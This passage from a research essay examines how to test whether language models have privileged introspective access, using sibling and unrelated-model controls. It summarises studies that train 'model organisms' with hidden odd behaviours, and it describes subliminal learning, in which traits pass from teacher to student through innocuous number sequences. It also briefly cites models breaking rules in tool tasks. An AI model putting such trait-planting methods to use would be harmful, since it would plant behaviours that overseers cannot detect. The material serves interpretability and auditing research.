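The two-way comparisons between unrelated models are 2 × 2 grids, including Li and colleagues' crossovers and Karvonen and colleagues' null result with real conversations. Two models allow only two pairings, so a permutation test on models could never give a *p*-value below 0.5. The small standard errors in these studies don't measure how often a different pair of models would produce the same pattern.

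### Training all the siblings in the same way

Two siblings can show their traits equally often and still differ in how easily an observer can find those traits. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Model Organism Lottery* using *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have an odd behaviour. They made 61 from two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They trained some to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, some to favour Italian dishes, and some to mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters.

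For each behaviour, the researchers trained models with seven methods. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models showed the behaviour about equally often, mostly within 6 percentage points of a reference version. They then tried to discover the behaviours with activation oracles and other tools that inspect a model's internals. The success rate varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods differed between behaviours.

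They also trained 96 models on transcripts written by the first set, always using a teacher and a student from different base models. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3 per cent of the time in students of trained teachers, against 41.1 per cent in the directly trained models. The students showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, so the difference came from how they had learned it. Mixing training methods in a grid of siblings would therefore make some targets much harder to explain than others. The permutation test allows for this on average, but a target that no model can explain adds mostly noise.

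The order of the training data mattered much less than the training method. Szablewski and colleagues retrained the OLMo cake models twice with the data shuffled differently, and nearly all the scores stayed close to the originals. Even the exceptions changed much less than scores did between training methods. This suggests that models differing only in data order will usually behave as near-duplicates. But the tools were generally poor at detecting the cake behaviour, so the scores were low and had little room to vary. The researchers did not have the resources to repeat the check on behaviours that were easier to detect.

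Another of their experiments concerns the choice of reference model. Several of the tools examine the difference between the activations of the altered model and those of a reference. The main results used an ancestor, the checkpoint from before the DPO stage. For comparison, the researchers also used a sibling that had been through ordinary DPO, with shuffled data and without the odd behaviour. Roughly, if *g* is the effect of ordinary DPO on the activations, *g*′ is its effect in the sibling, and *q* is the effect of the odd behaviour, then

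altered model − ancestor = *g* + *q*

altered model − sibling = *q* + (*g* − *g*′)

Using the sibling as the reference removes most of the effect of ordinary training if *g* and *g*′ are similar, while using the ancestor leaves all of it in. In practice, activation oracles and steering often gave similar results with both references. The logit lens, which converts an internal vector directly into scores for possible next words, gave widely different results with the two.

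The study shows that an ancestor and a sibling are not interchangeable, though it does not measure a self-advantage, because none of these tools is a model explaining itself. A test of self-access that uses only the parent would have the same problem, since the target differs from its parent in both its trait and its general training. A sibling with the same general training isolates the trait better, and reporting both comparisons would show whether the conclusion depends on which model is used.

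### Cross-training may turn a sibling into a copy

Giving a sibling the same training data about the target may make the sibling more like the target, even though sharing the data seems fair. The reason is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. This worked mainly when the teacher and student had the same base model.

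Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that accounts for this. It says that, under suitable conditions, a student that starts from the teacher's original weights and learns to imitate its outputs will move in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. For squared error and small steps, the argument is short. Let the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by *δ*, and let *J* be the matrix that says how the outputs change with each weight. On any text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jδ*. A gradient step of size *η* that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*, and

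*δ* · (*ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*) = *η*‖*Jδ*‖² ≥ 0

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. For example, in a model with two weights, if *δ* = (3, 1), *J* = (1, 2) and *η* = 0.1, then *Jδ* = 5, the student's weights change by (0.5, 1), and its distance from the teacher falls from 3.16 to 2.5. If the two models have different starting weights, the student's *J* is also different, and its step can point away from the teacher's change.

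The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect or rule it out between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues measured the effect in small base models, using teachers with a preference for an animal. They trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model, then counted how many of the other students ended up more likely to name the animal than every control student. The last column gives the typical increase in that probability among the students counted, relative to a matched control.

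| Student's relation to the teacher's base model | Students above all controls | Median increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
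| OLMo: different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer was significantly above chance in every row, so it does not require a shared starting point. In OLMo, sharing only the random starting weights did not increase transfer. But in both families, transfer was far stronger when the student was a copy of the finished model from which the researchers had made the teacher. Two siblings fine-tuned from one checkpoint are related in the same way.

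Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few per cent.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traces the effect mostly to a single direction in the activations. Instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its activations along a vector, and fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a closely aligned direction. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the trait. Students also picked up random vectors that correspond to no trait. OLMo's vector for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers Qwen produced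 under the same trait, but vectors did improve prediction between two OLMo siblings.

These results suggest that cross-training a sibling on the target's outputs may turn it into a near copy of the target, though none of these studies tested this in an introspection experiment. If it does, the self-advantage would shrink for a reason unrelated to the target's access to itself. In the earlier invented example, where every explainer reports its own answer, cross-training might raise the sibling's agreement with the target from 90 to 97 per cent. The self-advantage would then fall from 10 points to 3, although neither model had become better at explaining. Cross-training should shift an unrelated model less, so it would affect the two kinds of control differently.

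The effect may be small. Cross-training usually teaches facts about the target's answers, such as their second character, but the theorem covers only imitation of the outputs themselves. Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks, disappeared with full fine-tuning, and mostly failed when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. However, Tang and colleagues observed it with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, so its limits are still disputed.

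Szablewski and colleagues avoided subliminal learning by giving teachers and students different base models, which is impossible if the control has to be a sibling. Experimenters can instead give the sibling ordinary prompts before and after cross-training and measure whether its answers have moved towards the target's. They should test this in both directions, because Tang and colleagues found that transfer could be much stronger in one direction than in the other. They could also train another sibling on the target's ordinary answers, with no questions about the target's behaviour. If that sibling then explained the target as well as the cross-trained one did, copying would be enough to account for the smaller gap.

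## What follows if a model beats its siblings but not an unrelated model?

If a model describes itself better than its siblings describe it, but no better than an unrelated model does, its reports probably carry information specific to that model. They do not establish privileged access, because the unrelated model has learned the same facts at least as well. This result would be surprising, because siblings share the model's coordinates and much of its behaviour, so they should be the hardest to beat.

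The table shows which interpretation each outcome best supports, assuming that all the explainers had equal training and the same evidence about the target.

| Beats siblings? | Beats unrelated models? | Best-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model has information about itself that none of the tested rivals could match. This is the best evidence for privileged access, though an untested rival might still match it. |
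| No | Yes | The advantage comes from something the lineage shares, such as coordinates or behaviour. |
| Yes | No | The model has information specific to itself, but an outsider can obtain it too. |
| No | No | The model has no measurable self-knowledge on this task, or the test left no room for any to appear. |

Li and colleagues' feature descriptions fit the second row. No published experiment seems to have produced the third row with both kinds of control, but separate experiments have produced each half of it. The Qwen3-8B that Guo and colleagues trained beat a sibling by about 9.5 points at explaining the effects of hints. Karvonen and colleagues found that, on natural prompts, Llama explained Qwen3-8B as well as Qwen3-8B explained itself.

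### An invented example

Suppose A and B are siblings with different traits, and C is an unrelated model. Each explainer answers yes-or-no questions about how A and B behave. The scores are invented and given as percentages.

| Explainer | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 61 |
| B | 62 | 69 |
| C | 74 | 73 |

Within the lineage, the crossover is

(70 + 69) − (62 + 61) = 16

or 8 points per model. A and B both total 131 across the two targets, so neither is the better explainer overall. Each model's reports fit its own behaviour better than its sibling's reports do, which means that they carry model-specific information. But C beats each sibling by 4 points on that sibling's own behaviour, so the information is not exclusive.

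Chance could produce part of this pattern. With 1,000 questions per target, the crossover of 16 points has a standard error of about 3.0 points, if the errors are independent. C's combined lead of 8 points has a standard error of about 2.9, so both results would probably appear again with a new set of questions. With 200 questions per target, the standard errors rise to 6.7 and 6.4. The crossover would still be more than twice its standard error, but C's lead could easily be due to chance.

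More questions would not show whether the pattern holds for other models, which requires more siblings and repeated training runs.

### A more capable outsider

The unrelated model may be better at explaining any model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), for example, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were correct. Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did. The paper attributes this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers, which helps it judge any model's answers.

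To remove that benefit, the researchers repeated the test without showing the answers. A model with a private sense of its own confidence should then have predicted itself better than the other model did. The paper again concludes that models have little privileged knowledge of their own correctness.

In the invented example, making C a target as well would separate skill from self-knowledge. Suppose that C scores 80 on itself and A scores 60 on C. The crossover between A and C is then

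(70 + 80) − (60 + 74) = 16

C is 12 points better on average, which hides A's advantage in describing itself. If C instead scored 73 on itself and A scored 69 on C, C would be 4 points better on both targets. The crossover would then be zero, and A would have no advantage on itself relative to C.

Experimenters could also add an unrelated model with about the same ability as A. Stronger models do not always do better, since Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations were more useful than those from other models, even when the other models were stronger.

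C could also gain a lead if training A to explain itself changes A's behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* describes fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour, which taught them to make some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour they were predicting. If experimenters score everyone against A's old behaviour, A loses points wherever its reports follow its new behaviour, a problem C doesn't have. Measuring A's behaviour again after training and rescoring its reports would show how much of C's lead comes from this.

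### Siblings that describe themselves

B might explain A badly because fine-tuning damaged its ability to explain, or because the prompt format did not suit it. The example gives little support to either possibility, since B explains itself about as well as A does. A more likely problem is *projection*, in which B reports its own behaviour when asked about A's.

To detect projection, experimenters can separate the questions on which A and B behave alike from those on which they differ. In this invented breakdown, A is the target, and it behaves like its sibling B on 800 of 1,000 questions.

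| Explainer | Siblings alike (800) | Siblings differ (200) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B, projecting | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| B, uninformed | 65% | 50% | 62% |
| C | 74% | 74% | 74% |

An explainer with no information about A should get about half of the 200 questions right. B's score of 30 per cent means that it gives its own behaviour 70 per cent of the time, and A gives its own behaviour equally often. Both siblings could be projecting, that is, working out their own answer and reporting it whichever model the question is about. If so, projection alone would produce the whole 8-point gap. C's behaviour may be so unlike A's that C learned in training not to project.

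The uninformed version of B has the same total score but does not tend to describe itself. Here A and C have both learned something about A's behaviour that B has not.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made a similar division with real, unrelated models. They trained classifiers to predict from a question alone whether a target model would answer it correctly. One classifier used the target's activations at the last token of the question. The others used activations from a different model that had read the same question.

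Across all questions, the target's own activations gave no reliable advantage. Gemma-2-9B's activations did give it an advantage on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models, so they seem to be more informative in general. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones. A classifier could therefore predict the target quite well from signs that another model would succeed.

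Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same classifiers only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. Classifiers using the target's own activations now did better for all three models on all three factual datasets, by about 5 per cent of the possible improvement. They had no advantage in mathematics. Adding the larger Qwen-3-32B as another comparison model weakened the advantage on one factual dataset, but it remained significant for every target on the other two.

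That advantage was small, at most 0.034 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is also hard to interpret because it was measured on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If Llama's activations indicate that Llama will fail, a classifier trained on all questions will tend to predict that Qwen will fail too, which is always wrong on these questions. Part of the advantage may therefore come from misleading signals in the outsider rather than useful ones in the target. Even so, the results show how an outsider can match a target overall while the target still has some information of its own.

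### Facts that an outsider can infer

C may have worked out A's behaviour from the evidence the experimenters gave it. They can test this by varying the evidence, for example by showing C none, 10 or 50 of A's answers. If C scores 74 only after seeing many answers, it is inferring facts about A in particular. If it scores 74 without seeing any, A probably behaves much as other models do, and C needs only a general idea of how models behave.

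The amount of behaviour specific to a model varies greatly between tasks. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates it for 12 models on nine behavioural tests. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, separately for each exam subject. For each model, the researchers calculated

specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

where *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models. The ceiling *c* is the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach, given the noise in the measurements. With invented values of 0.6 for *r* and 0.9 for *c*, the specific share is about 0.56. The real estimates ranged from about 0.04 for which exam subjects a model finds hard to about 0.97 for breaking rules in tasks with tools. An outsider's success says little about self-knowledge on the exam subjects, because there is almost nothing specific to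 know.

In the same study, models that saw the exact test questions predicted their own rates with an average correlation of 0.24. The average of the other models' answers about themselves correlated with the target's rates at 0.35. The other models' measured behaviour, which can be collected without questioning the target, correlated at 0.53.

Even if a model predicts its own behaviour less accurately than an unrelated model does, its predictions may still contain information that the other model's lack. The researchers tested this with a partial correlation, which measures how well a model's predictions track its behaviour after removing what the other models' behaviour already predicts. The correlation averaged 0.12 (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.20), so the models' predictions did add a little information, mainly on tests of discrimination and of giving in to users.

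The paper acknowledges that the added information was not necessarily self-knowledge. A model might understand something useful about the test questions that the average of other models' behaviour does not capture. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave predictions at least as good as asking the model about itself. Each model's answers also predicted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with a correlation of 0.25 for other models and 0.27 for itself. These reports contained hardly any model-specific information, unlike those in the invented example.

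A similar check would work for A, B and C. C gets 260 of 1,000 questions about A wrong, and experimenters could compare how often A and B are right on those 260. If A does clearly better than B, A has information about itself that C missed, despite C's higher score. Experimenters should repeat the check with B as the target, in case A is just less likely than B to make the same mistakes as C.

### Does C refute privileged access?

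If privileged access means describing oneself better than every other model can, C's success shows that A lacks it, whatever C's size or the reason it succeeds. Binder and colleagues' definition leads to much the same conclusion if C has had the same training data as A, because it explicitly allows the rival to be stronger. But they define introspection fact by fact, so A could still have introspective access to some of the facts that C gets wrong.

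Under Song and colleagues' definition, C refutes the claim only if it uses no more computation than A. A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it processes. If A has 8 billion weights and C has 70 billion, C needs almost nine times as much computation for the same text, so its higher score would leave the claim open. If C also had 8 billion weights and used no more tokens, its higher score would refute the claim. The price of running each model is irrelevant because the definition counts computation, not hardware efficiency.

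Experimenters could make the comparison fairer by giving A the same amount of computation as C, perhaps by letting it answer each question eight times and taking its most common answer. They could also train a small unrelated model to imitate C. If that model beat A, C's extra computation would no longer explain why A lost.

Training makes the definition harder to apply. Song and colleagues compare the model with a third party "without special knowledge of the situation". Thousands of recorded answers from A might count as special knowledge, and it is unclear whether the computation used to learn from them should count as well. A has usually been trained on its own behaviour too, so the most sensible approach is to give both explainers the same training and compare how much computation each needs to answer.

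A loss to C does not prove that A lacks a private source of information. Someone who has been drinking can feel his own unsteadiness as nobody else can, yet a police officer with a breathalyser will judge better how drunk he is. A might likewise have a private but unreliable source of information about facts that C infers from outside. Such a source would not count as introspection under Song and colleagues' definition, which requires it to be more reliable than the outsider's method. If A beats its siblings but not C, that is good evidence that A's reports are specific to A, but it does not prove that A has privileged access.

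### Outsiders that are not language models

A comparison model much simpler than a language model can settle how much computation the task takes. Singh and colleagues used such models to re-examine two earlier experiments.

The first was Ji-An and colleagues' test of whether models can predict labels computed from their own activations. It used sentences about everyday actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love or hate her.

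The linear classifiers that matched or beat the models on labels taken from the main axis of variation used only the average of each sentence's input embeddings, which contains no information about word order. They had as many labelled examples as the models and needed far less computation because they ran none of the target's layers, so they are valid comparisons even under Song and colleagues' definition.

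Ji-An and colleagues also trained a classifier on the activations to recognise unethical actions, and used its labels. A model could predict these labels by judging the actions, without access to its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier. The classifier still picked out a definite direction in the activations, but that direction no longer corresponded to ethics. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

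If the models had been reading their own activations, the new direction should in principle have been as readable as the old one. But a model may hardly use a direction fitted to random labels, so it could fail to report that direction and still be able to report the ones it does use. Singh and colleagues claim only that the original results can be explained without privileged access.

The second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerned conflicts between what a model knows and what its prompt claims, for example that Rome is the capital of France. The researchers measured how often they could decode "Paris" and "Rome" from the model's internal states, and divided the results for each name into three levels. The model then had to predict the level from examples.

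Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the embeddings of two names from the prompt, such as France and Rome. The table gives the share of levels that each method predicted correctly.

| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier, subject and false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
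| Classifier, true and false answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The classifiers did at least as well in every case, perhaps because models store common names differently from rare ones. The levels can clearly be predicted without access to the model's internal states, but the comparison was unequal because each classifier learned from 450 examples, while the models had only 30 in their prompts. The classifiers in the first experiment did not have this advantage.

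### Strict privileged access and neurofeedback

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, say that a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if two conditions hold:

- An observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity.
- The model can access it because its internal states encode it.

In the invented example, C's success counts against the first condition if C saw only text. It would not count if C had read A's activations, because C would then have had more information than the condition allows the observer.

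Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control such a quantity, which is a different skill from reporting it. In human neurofeedback, people watch a signal computed from their brain activity and learn to change it, often without knowing what it measures. The version for language models works as follows:

1. The researchers tell the model to maximise a score, but to reply with the same given sentence every time.
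2. They average the model's activations over that sentence at one layer. A classifier turns the average into a probability *p*, for example that the sentence is positive in tone.
3. They give the model a score of 100*p*, rounded down. In a second condition the score is 100 minus this number, and in a third it is random.
4. They repeat this for 50 turns, then compare *p* between the first two conditions. They also ask the model whether the sentence is positive or negative.

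The model cannot raise its score by writing more cheerful text, although it could in one of Ji-An and colleagues' experiments on control. An observer who reads the conversation sees only a repeated sentence and a list of numbers, and cannot tell from them what the classifier measures.

The researchers tested two Llama and two Qwen models on tone, moral acceptability and truth, at five depths in each model. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction. More than half of these concerned tone, and 19 came from Qwen3-8B. The differences in *p* were all less than half a standard deviation, which is small by the usual standard. When the researchers told the models that the score came from their activations, only 38 comparisons were significant.

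Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models do not reliably control these quantities, but they accept that failure on this task does not rule out the ability. They corrected for the number of tests, so the significant results are too numerous to be luck, but those results may not show control either. On the task about tone, *p* tended to rise in all three conditions. If it averaged 0.6, the model would see scores of about 60 in the first condition and 40 in the second. Higher scores might work like praise and make the conversation more positive, which would raise *p* in the first condition without any control by the model. Researchers could test this explanation by replaying the scores from one session in another, where they would no longer depend on the model's activations.
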